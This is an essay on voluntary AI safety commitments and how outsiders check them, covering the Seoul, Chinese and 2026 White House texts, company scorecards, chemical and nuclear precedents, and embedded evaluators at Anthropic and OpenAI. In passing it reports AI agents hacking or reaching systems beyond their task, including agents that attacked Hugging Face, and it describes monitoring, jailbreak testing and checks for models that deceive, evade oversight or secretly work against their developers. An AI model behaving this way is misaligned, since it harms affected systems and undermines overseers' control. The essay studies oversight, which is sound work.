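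Specifying which models a commitment covers causes more trouble. The 2023 text applied its testing promise only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company that trailed OpenAI could keep releasing new models without being obliged to test them. The Seoul definition also covers models that match the most capable ones, but a company can still argue that its own model is less capable than those.

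A commitment that covers "every model we release under a new name or version number" is easier to sign and to check than one based on a threshold of computing power, even though the threshold looks more objective. A Chinese developer has a good reason to refuse a threshold, because the figure would hint at how many advanced chips it has, and American officials would like to know where it got them. Outsiders can see a new name or version number, but they couldn't check the computing figure. However, this wording leaves out models the company uses only in-house.

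Some commitments promise an act so vague that nobody can fail to do it. The Seoul signatories agreed "to work toward information sharing", and a company could claim to have done that by holding a meeting on the subject. One promise in the Accord is too strict. Its signatories are to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", but three of them had already disclosed incidents of roughly this kind, including four at Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Taken literally, the sentence makes the next incident a breach however careful the company was, so the company's lawyers will probably treat it as an aspiration.

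A promise to follow a procedure avoids both problems. A company can control whether it runs a named test before release, or whether an alarm sounds when an agent contacts an outside computer. It can keep such a promise even if the model later does harm, which matters to a developer that fears lawsuits. An American company may also worry that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against businesses that mislead consumers, would investigate if it published a promise and then ignored it. The commitment can also leave out any preamble about human extinction, so that a developer that thinks the worst dangers are remote can still agree to the test.

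Developers dislike calendar dates because dates reveal their release plans and leave no room for delay. "Before release" usually works as well, provided the text says whether a trial with selected customers counts as a release. A calendar date is better for anything the company does only once. The Seoul text is the only one of the four that set a clear deadline from the start, and anyone could check whether a signatory had published a safety framework by the time the summit in France began.

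The Seoul text lets a company withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Because the company itself judges what is disproportionate, it can justify almost any omission. A better commitment would require the company to always publish a short list of facts, such as the date of the test and whether the model reached the danger threshold, and let it keep everything else private.

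The Seoul text also shows how to name an inspector without giving power to a foreigner. It asks companies to share the details they cannot publish with trusted parties, including their "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. Zhipu's signature therefore gave British and South Korean officials no right to see anything. That probably made it easier for Zhipu to sign, but it also means that an American rival must rely on the Chinese government's account of what it saw. Another clause asks each company to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess its risks, so a company could comply by saying that they don't. An outside party could ask for slightly more by letting the developer choose a tester from its own country, provided the developer publishes the tester's name.

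Sometimes outsiders cannot read the commitment at all. An executive order of June 2, 2026 led to a voluntary US framework for reviewing advanced models, but the government kept the framework confidential. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to release the framework. Confidentiality may persuade a company to share more, but then only the government can check whether the company kept its commitment.

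A developer will also reasonably want to be able to change or leave its commitment. Tests go out of date within months, and a company that expects its rivals to cheat won't sign something it can never leave. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach as long as they publish the change and their reasons. It doesn't require advance notice, however, so a company could weaken its rules on the day of a release and publish its reasons at the same time. Sixty days' notice would prevent this and be only a small burden on an honest developer, and a promise to keep old versions online would let outsiders see what had changed.

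### How Chinese developers came to make similar promises

The organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. In December, Zhipu and 16 others, including DeepSeek, signed the Chinese version. The two lists together contain 32 companies, counting Zhipu once, and Singer finds that they include most companies that make powerful generative models.

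The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the Chinese commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the ministry guides, led the work. Singer found similar promises and some identical language in the Seoul and Chinese texts, and he sees this as good reason to think the first directly inspired the second. In both, companies promise to red-team their models for severe threats, report what the models can and cannot do, set up internal safety structures, study the risks, and use AI to help solve global problems.

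The resemblance is closest in the least demanding promises. Before its discussion of danger thresholds, the Seoul text has a paragraph of "current best practices" that repeats the 2023 White House list almost item by item. Most of the overlap that Singer describes is in that older material. So by the end of 2024, Chinese developers had promised much of what American companies had promised the White House about a year and a half earlier, without accepting any American authority.

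The main thing missing from the Chinese companies' commitments is a threshold. A Seoul signatory has to say in advance which risks it would find intolerable, and to hold back a model if it cannot get the risk below that level. The Chinese companies promised to test, but without a threshold nobody can say that a particular result should have stopped a release. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to use AI to boost the economy and reassure companies after an earlier crackdown on technology firms. The companies may also have had their own reason, since a company trying to catch up has little to gain from a threshold that could block its releases.

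The Chinese text does go further than the Seoul text on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and it includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects, which the Seoul text lacks. That line matters a great deal for DeepSeek, which publishes its model weights and cannot recall them afterward. A revised version launched in Shanghai in July 2025 reportedly added promises on international cooperation and on the risks of the most advanced models. Those additions would bring it closer to the Seoul text if companies went on to set thresholds.

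These commitments are the best example of developers in rival countries moving towards the same safety practice without a shared authority. But the evidence so far covers only what they promised, and signing takes much less work than testing. The Chinese promise may also be less voluntary than it looks. Singer points out that recommendations and a joint pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects a pledge to turn into regulation has good reason to sign it and maintain good relations with the ministry. A foreign researcher who thought DeepSeek had broken its promise would lack the ministry's influence and could do little except say so in public.

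According to Singer, a governance idea lasts longer in China if people can trace it to Chinese roots, and Beijing often starts its own version before it joins an international one. For example, it launched a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed a British-led declaration on AI safety in November 2023. A foreign group that wants Chinese developers to adopt a test might therefore write it so that a Chinese standards body could reissue it under its own name. The group would lose the credit, which hardly matters, but it would also lose control of the wording. The standards body might drop the strictest clause, much as the Beijing commitments left out the thresholds in the Seoul ones.

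### The White House Accord and its late deadlines

The leaders of six American companies signed the Accord with President Trump, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments. The Accord describes how "every company" that trains and deploys frontier models should behave, but only the companies that signed have committed to it.

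It sets out four layers of control, which can be followed through a single safeguard, an alarm that sounds when an AI agent contacts a computer outside its task:

- The company builds internal controls that monitor its models during training and after release, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The alarm is one of these controls.
- An internal team checks that the controls work. It might send an agent to a forbidden address on purpose and see whether the alarm sounds.
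- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. It could repeat the exercise without telling the engineers when.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find. If the alarm failed three times in ten, the committee should ask why, and when that will change.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies have long used similar arrangements so that managers aren't the only people who decide whether their own controls work.

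Accounts of the Accord differ on how strongly it commits the companies. National Law Review and Infosecurity Magazine write that companies "should" set up the four layers, while Republic World writes that they "must". Republic World and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quote the Accord's wording, which is between the two in strength. Each layer begins with a plain verb, such as "implement" or "designate". Near the end, the signatories say they believe the controls are critical and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

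The difference between "should" and "will" would matter a good deal in a text with deadlines. Because "should" describes good behaviour, a company that falls short can say it is working on it. If the text says the company "will" do something by a given date, missing that date breaks a promise. The Accord had no dates, so even with the strongest verb, a company with no auditor in November could have replied that it was still looking for one.

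The Accord also left the auditor's job undefined. National Law Review's list of omissions includes the auditor's qualifications and independence, testing methods, and any duty to publish the results. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that the Accord names no common auditor. Each company can therefore hire, pay and instruct its own auditor, then tell the public that there are no problems. An auditor chosen this way may still do honest work, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

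In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force started work that month and told developers to report incidents. On December 3, 65 days after the signing, its members met representatives of the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines. CNA published the main points of the White House's statement.

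| Layer | By December 31, 2026 | By January 31, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | Have minimum internal standards |
| Internal team | Form it | |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | |
| Board committee | | "Aim to" meet and review compliance |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". I agree, because on January 1 a journalist can ask six companies who their auditor is, and a refusal will be hard to explain. But of the three things due by then, only the process for internal controls has to be announced. A company could form its team and hire its auditor without telling anyone outside the government.

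The reported deadlines also don't cover the audit itself. A company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31 who didn't start work until the summer. Its board committee could then meet in January with nothing from the auditor to read. The company may also hire the auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit against. And since the companies will only "aim to" hold the committee meeting, a company that misses the date can still claim to have kept its commitment.

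The companies had 28 days after the meeting to hire an auditor. Few outsiders know how to assess an advanced model, so a company in a hurry may pick an auditor it already pays for other work. That would meet the deadline but add to the doubts about independence. A date for the first audit report, and a promise to publish at least the auditor's name and overall conclusion, would have helped outsiders more than a quick appointment.

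### From a slogan to a clause

Suppose a developer offers to announce that "we will test our models for serious risks". It could keep this promise by asking a model one question about poisons, and nobody could show that it had done too little. An outside party might send back this clause:

> From March 1, 2027, the company will not release a model under a new name or version number until it has tested how much the model helps a person with a biology degree to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen. "Release" includes publishing the weights and any trial with outside customers. The company will fix the method and the failing score in writing before testing starts. A named university institute will run its own test. The company will not release a model that reaches the failing score in either test. By the day of release, it will publish the model's name, the dates of both tests, an outline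 of the methods, the failing score and both results. It will announce any change to this promise 60 days before the change takes effect and keep the old text online.

A stranger who notices a new model on March 20 can now look for the company's page about it. The company has broken its promise if there is no page, if the page shows a failing score, or if the institute says it never tested the model. The stranger doesn't need to know any biology to check this, though judging whether the failing score was sensible would take an expert.

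A developer that fears for its secrets will probably refuse. It might still sign this:

> Starting March 1, 2027, the company's staff will test each new flagship model before its public release to see whether it gives serious help in making a biological weapon. They will set the method and the failing score in writing before testing starts. Within 30 days after release, the company will publish the model's name, the date of the test, and a statement by a named executive on whether the model reached the failing score. If the company released the model without the test or despite a failing score, it will say so and give a reason. It may change this policy at any time and will publish the new text.

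| Change | Why the developer wants it | What the change loses |
|---|---|---|
| Only "flagship" models | It need not test minor updates | The company decides what counts, and a specialised biology model could escape |
| Customer trials no longer count as release | Early trials reveal its plans | Thousands of outsiders could use an untested model |
| Its own staff do all the testing | Nobody else touches an unreleased model | No independent person knows how hard the staff tried |
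| It publishes only whether the model reached the failing score | Rivals cannot see how strong the model is | Outsiders cannot spot a near miss or a badly chosen score |
| It reports up to 30 days after release | Paperwork cannot hold up a launch | A breach can stay hidden for a month |
| It may release anyway if it gives a reason | It never has to shelve a profitable model | The test no longer stops anything by itself |
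| It may change the policy without notice | It can leave if its rivals don't test | It can drop the promise the day before a release |

The weaker clause gives up a lot, but it is much better than the slogan. After each flagship release, the company must say whether it ran the test. Silence for more than 30 days is a breach that anyone can see, and a false statement can be traced to a named executive. The option to skip the test and explain why may also help persuade a developer that fears lawsuits, because it can keep its word without promising to run the test on schedule.

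The outside party can't win back every loss, so it should start with the ones that matter most for this developer. If the company publishes its model weights, the 30-day delay is among the worst, because people all over the world will have copies by the time anyone notices a problem. Having the statement appear before the weights would be worth giving up some detail about the results. If the company offers its model only through its own servers, the delay does less harm because the company can withdraw a dangerous model, so an outside tester would be a better thing to ask for.

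The company can also make up for some of the secrecy by publishing a hash of its full test report on the day of release. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing a single letter of the file produces a different string. The hash reveals nothing useful about the report. But if a dispute broke out a year later, the company could show the report to somebody both sides trusted, who could use the hash to confirm that the report had not changed since the release. This would not prove that the staff had tested honestly.

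The weaker clause could also expire after two releases, which would make it easier for a wary developer to sign. If the developer has kept its word by then, the outside party can offer to renew the clause and ask for one of the missing pieces, perhaps a tester from the developer's own country.

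## Checking whether a voluntary commitment is kept

After a developer promises to test its models, someone still has to check whether it ran the tests. Outsiders can do this in six main ways, listed here roughly in order of the access they need.

| Means of checking | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Would a distrustful developer accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the developer published what it promised | Private practice; whether the documents are true | Yes, because it writes them |
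| Questionnaires | Practices that it never thought to publish | Whether the answers are true | Probably, if it can leave questions blank |
| Staff reports | A skipped test, or a manager who overruled one | How typical the complaint is | No, though it cannot always prevent them |
| Tests of released models | Whether the safeguards work now | What the company did before release; models it uses only in-house | It may have no say |
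| Government tests before release | Dangerous abilities, while there is time to act | Trouble earlier in development | Perhaps from its own government |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether internal records match public claims | Anything outside the agreed scope | Rarely at first |

Questionnaires work best when they ask for facts that a third party can confirm. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that the American and British government institutes and three private groups had tested its o3 model before release. It said it had given them early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the versions it was considering for launch. Any of those bodies could contradict the answer if it were false, which nobody could do if a company said only that it "works with external experts".

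Employees may know things that no document records. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that employees show outside researchers their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). But one unhappy engineer may be wrong, and an engineer in Hangzhou who talks to a foreign group takes a serious risk. Inviting leaks will also confirm the developer's fear of spying. The foreign group would do better to ask the developer to name a contact in its own country, perhaps a board member or a university, to whom staff can report broken commitments.

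Anyone can test a released model, and a developer that publishes the model's weights can't stop them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The US commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI, so DeepSeek could easily dismiss them as trade policy. A university in a neutral country could repeat the test, and its results would be harder to dismiss.

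Rare failures take a lot of testing to find. If a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. Tests of a released model also cannot show whether the company tested it before release, since an untested model may behave well by luck.

Testing before release gives the developer a chance to fix what the testers find. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Such access depends on the company's continued goodwill. Anthropic, for example, reportedly refused to give Britain's institute its latest model. Private groups do similar work. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of how long the model could work alone, whether it would deceive or evade oversight, and how much it could help with laboratory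 work and cyberattacks.

Some reviews fall between testing a model and stationing an inspector at the company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the raw reasoning those models write before they answer, and private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote each company a confidential report, and the companies approved which private facts could appear in the public one. Because METR assessed whole companies and did not wait for a product launch, it could examine models the companies might never release.

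### Sixteen companies, scored on what they published

The most thorough check of a voluntary AI commitment used only public documents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by December 31, 2024, so press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest.

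The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

| Commitment | Points available | OpenAI | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sharing information | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 | 0 |
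| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 4 |

Apple scored 4/30 (13.3%). It earned its points for joining a safety consortium that a US agency had set up, reporting what its model can do, supporting safety research and advancing privacy. It had signed only five months before the cut-off. OpenAI scored 25/30 (83.3%). It lost points for, among other things, not showing that it had a programme to detect insider threats and not reporting its model's limitations.

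Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Full marks were worth four points, the same as Apple's total score.

The revised paper's text and its tables also give different scores. The text gives Palantir, an American data analysis company, no points for protecting model weights, but the tables give it all three. Using the tables' score for Palantir raises the average for weight security from 17% to 23% and cuts the number of companies at zero from 11 to 10. Microsoft scores 83% in the text and 73% in the table of indicators. The overall average hardly changes, and is about 53% when calculated from the table's totals. The abstract that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025 uses the figures from the text. The highest and lowest scores are the same either way, but a ranking of the companies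 between them is less reliable.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that followed in September averaged 42.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's businesses better. Palantir and Salesforce, for example, joined in September and are not mainly known for training advanced models. The two-month difference is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off. Inflection was an exception in the first group, scoring only 37%.

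The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 39%. Some of this gap comes from the scoring method, because most companies that earned the point for a forum that shares information on risks earned it through their membership in the Frontier Model Forum.

### What a score can get wrong

A secretive company that keeps its promise can score badly, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might say nothing about an excellent programme for catching employees who steal model weights, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. According to the text, only Anthropic showed that it had such a programme. The result would be the same whether the other 15 companies had none or all had one and kept quiet. Chinese developers that fear losing secrets would be especially likely to score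 low for this reason.

A company can score well for doing what it would have done anyway. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, but as Wang and colleagues recognise, a company that wants to sell a model will report this without any promise to the White House. OpenAI's 83% therefore measures how much it disclosed about the promised practices, but doesn't show how many of those practices the promise caused.

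Broad wording also makes a commitment harder to judge. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platform hinders the detection of child abuse. Companies judge themselves even more generously than the scorers do. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report software flaws, but got no point because it didn't specify that they covered its AI systems. Companies could help by publishing a web page like Anthropic's, which lists each of its commitments and what it has done about it.

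To isolate the effect of a promise, a researcher would need to know what each company did before it signed, and what similar companies did without signing. Suppose signatories ran 40% of the promised practices beforehand and 70% two years later, while comparable companies that didn't sign went from 30% to 50%. The signatories improved by 30 points and the others by 20, so the promise may account for the remaining 10. (These numbers are invented.)

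Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so they could not make this comparison. Somebody could still reconstruct the starting point from web pages archived in June 2023. Finding comparable companies that did not sign would be harder, because signatories may already be more careful and the others may copy them. Concentrating on expensive practices that no law requires and customers never ask about would help, since a company is least likely to adopt those on its own. An evaluator with access to internal records could also check when the company decided to start a test and what reason its staff gave.

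### Safety frameworks after Seoul, and Chinese developers

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because they set a deadline of February 2025 for publishing a safety framework. In 2025, METR counted 12 companies with such frameworks. Ten had signed at the summit in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Nvidia and the start-up Magic, joined later. METR did not list the remaining six original signatories (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu), though some may have had more general AI policies.

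Ten of 16 is a good result for a promise without a penalty. Several of the frameworks appeared in the weeks before the summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before they signed, so the promise produced at most seven of the ten. One of those seven, from xAI, was a draft that applied only to future models, and the company took about six months to finish it instead of the three it had allowed itself. Counting frameworks also doesn't measure whether companies follow them.

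Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, and two other Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. None of the three is on METR's list. The Future of Life Institute, which asks a panel of experts to grade developers' safety practices, gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades in July 2025. In December, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba all received grades in the D range, as did Meta and xAI. The highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic.

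The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so, like the White House scores, they can misjudge secretive companies. Chinese developers also report to their own regulators, and a panel that reads public documents gives them little credit for that. The American government's test of DeepSeek is better evidence of weak safeguards because it measured how the model behaved. None of these assessments shows whether the 17 Chinese companies kept their December 2024 promises. Those promises set no danger thresholds, so a bad result is not necessarily a breach.

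### What chemical companies and nuclear plants learned

American chemical companies made similar safety promises much earlier. After a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry feared tougher laws. Its American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required members to follow codes on matters including pollution and accident prevention. The program had no outside inspections or explicit penalties in its early years, but researchers could compare companies that joined with those that did not.

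In a 2000 study, the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the emissions of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with those of other chemical companies between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. They could do so because US law required plants to report their toxic chemical releases each year. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little.

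Members may have improved in ways that emissions data do not capture, such as preventing accidents. But the finding has held up reasonably well. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members and estimated that participation raised toxic air pollution by about 16%. By then, the association had begun requiring certification by outside auditors.

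The evidence from the chemical industry applies only partly to AI. Responsible Care attracted the companies that polluted more, while the first AI companies to sign the White House commitments scored better. Researchers could also compare thousands of chemical plants, which had a legal duty to report what they released. There are few developers of advanced AI, and no similar public record shows how many dangerous requests their models answer each year. Without one, it might take much longer to notice that an AI programme had failed as Responsible Care did.

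After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every American company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watches and interviews people who work there, and rates the plant. The institute shares the rating with the chief executives of its member companies but not with the public. A poor rating can raise the plant's insurance costs.

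In his 1994 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees credited this system with improving how operators ran their plants. Emergency shutdowns fell steeply over the following years. But the federal regulator also tightened its rules in that period, and every operator joined the system, so there are no plants outside it for comparison.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much the institute relied on the regulator. The institute's inspectors criticised the plant for years, but it did not change. In 1987, the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner a damning letter about its management, and senior executives left.

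Several conditions made it easier for nuclear operators to inspect each other. Most had regional monopolies and did not compete for customers, so they had little to lose by showing a neighbour how they worked. They also believed that one bad accident could close every plant in the country. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a company may hope to gain if a rival has an accident. No American regulator can shut down an AI developer the way the nuclear regulator can shut down a plant. A distrustful developer would like the system's private reports best, but at Peach Bottom those reports achieved little until someone could act on them.

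### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator can look for problems that tests of a finished model miss. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face went wrong much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models and hoped to do this work itself, adds that some dangers depend on whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model and how its staff respond to a warning, neither of which a tester can judge from the model alone.

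Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company that it would pay directly. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators, however, had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a stronger arrangement with METR, which accepts no payment for its assessments. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, confidential legal material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's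 findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

- At the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started here with a review of one chapter of a risk report.
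- Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly.
- METR has the highest level, with employee-like access and similar publication rights.

Another METR review showed what such access can reveal. From mid-August to late October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the review was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before them (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

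METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

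Someone who had only the public report could not have reached that conclusion. Anthropic had one of the best scores for public disclosure under the White House commitments, yet its report gave a misleading impression on a question that its safety policy depends on. The disagreement was about a difficult judgement, and METR did not accuse the company of lying, but the case shows that a company with a good disclosure record can still give an incomplete account.

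METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative, so readers had to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, though outsiders can't tell how much each one influenced the decision. METR was at least allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers can see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence.

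### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors on November 16, two months after Altman's promise, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research and Transluce published their terms, so readers can compare them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

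| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, no end date announced | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
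| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Main limit on publishing | Narrow redactions | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what staff said, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only in-house |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the staff's internal messages. Apollo Research's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the team must involve the company before having a substantial conversation. An engineer who wants to report a skipped test therefore has to do so with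 the employer's knowledge.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce and OpenAI have also agreed on a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. That is a fair reading, because Altman's phrase had a fairly plain meaning and one of OpenAI's assessors has said that it does not have that kind of access.

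It is also hard to say which promise, if any, led to the programme. OpenAI linked it to the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise. California had also just sued the company over its safety record, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so OpenAI had good reasons to admit outsiders that month even if Altman had promised nothing.

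There is a separate doubt about Goodfire's independence. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its role looks more like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an outside party checking whether a promise was kept should rely more on the other three.

### Terms that a wary developer might accept

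A developer that fears for its secrets might accept something like Anthropic's lowest level of access, though it will not let foreigners work in its offices or log in to its systems. An evaluator from its own country could check one claim, such as whether staff ran the promised biological test before the last release. The developer would approve the evaluator's text before publication. Because this gives the developer a lot of control, the evaluator should insist on the right to say publicly what it asked to see and what the developer refused.

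Transluce has the right to report which of its access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and it will do so, along with how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. Apollo Research can likewise announce that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee said. These disclosures contain almost no information about a model, but they make it much harder to present a limited check as a full one.

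The developer can also let one trusted body read everything. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For a Chinese developer, a university that its own ministry trusts might fill this role. Foreign rivals would still have to trust the university, but they would know that somebody other than the company's managers had seen the evidence.

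## Responding when a commitment is broken or withdrawn

When a check shows that a developer hasn't done what it promised, an outside party should find out why before it responds. The developer may be late, may read its promise more narrowly than everyone else does, may have openly rewritten it, or may have decided to give it up. The reason matters because a late document may only mean that a team is short of staff, while dropping a promise is a decision by the people in charge.

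### Late, reinterpreted, revised or dropped

xAI missed the three-month deadline it had set itself for finishing its safety framework. It published the draft in February 2025, and the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, pointed out in May that no final version had appeared. xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, on July 9, and the finished framework on August 20. It gave no public explanation for the delay at the time. A late document may do little harm, but in this case the company launched a flagship model while it had no final framework to judge the launch against.

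Google was accused of breaking its safety commitments after it released an "experimental" model without a safety report. In 2023, the company had promised the White House a report on each significant new model it released to the public. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, labeled it "experimental" and let anyone use it for free within days, but published no safety report. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that a model card (a short document on what a model can do and how it was tested) would follow when the model became generally available. On Google's reading, a company could offer an "experimental" model to millions of people and owe them no report until it changed the label. Google published a card on April 16, which outside experts found thin. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was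 keeping them, and that Britain's AI Security Institute was among those that had tested the model.

Anthropic openly changed its promise to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, which had been in its safety policy since 2023. Under the version that took effect on February 24, 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while rivals raced ahead. He was reasoning like the developer in the earlier example that tests only if it is confident its rival will test too.

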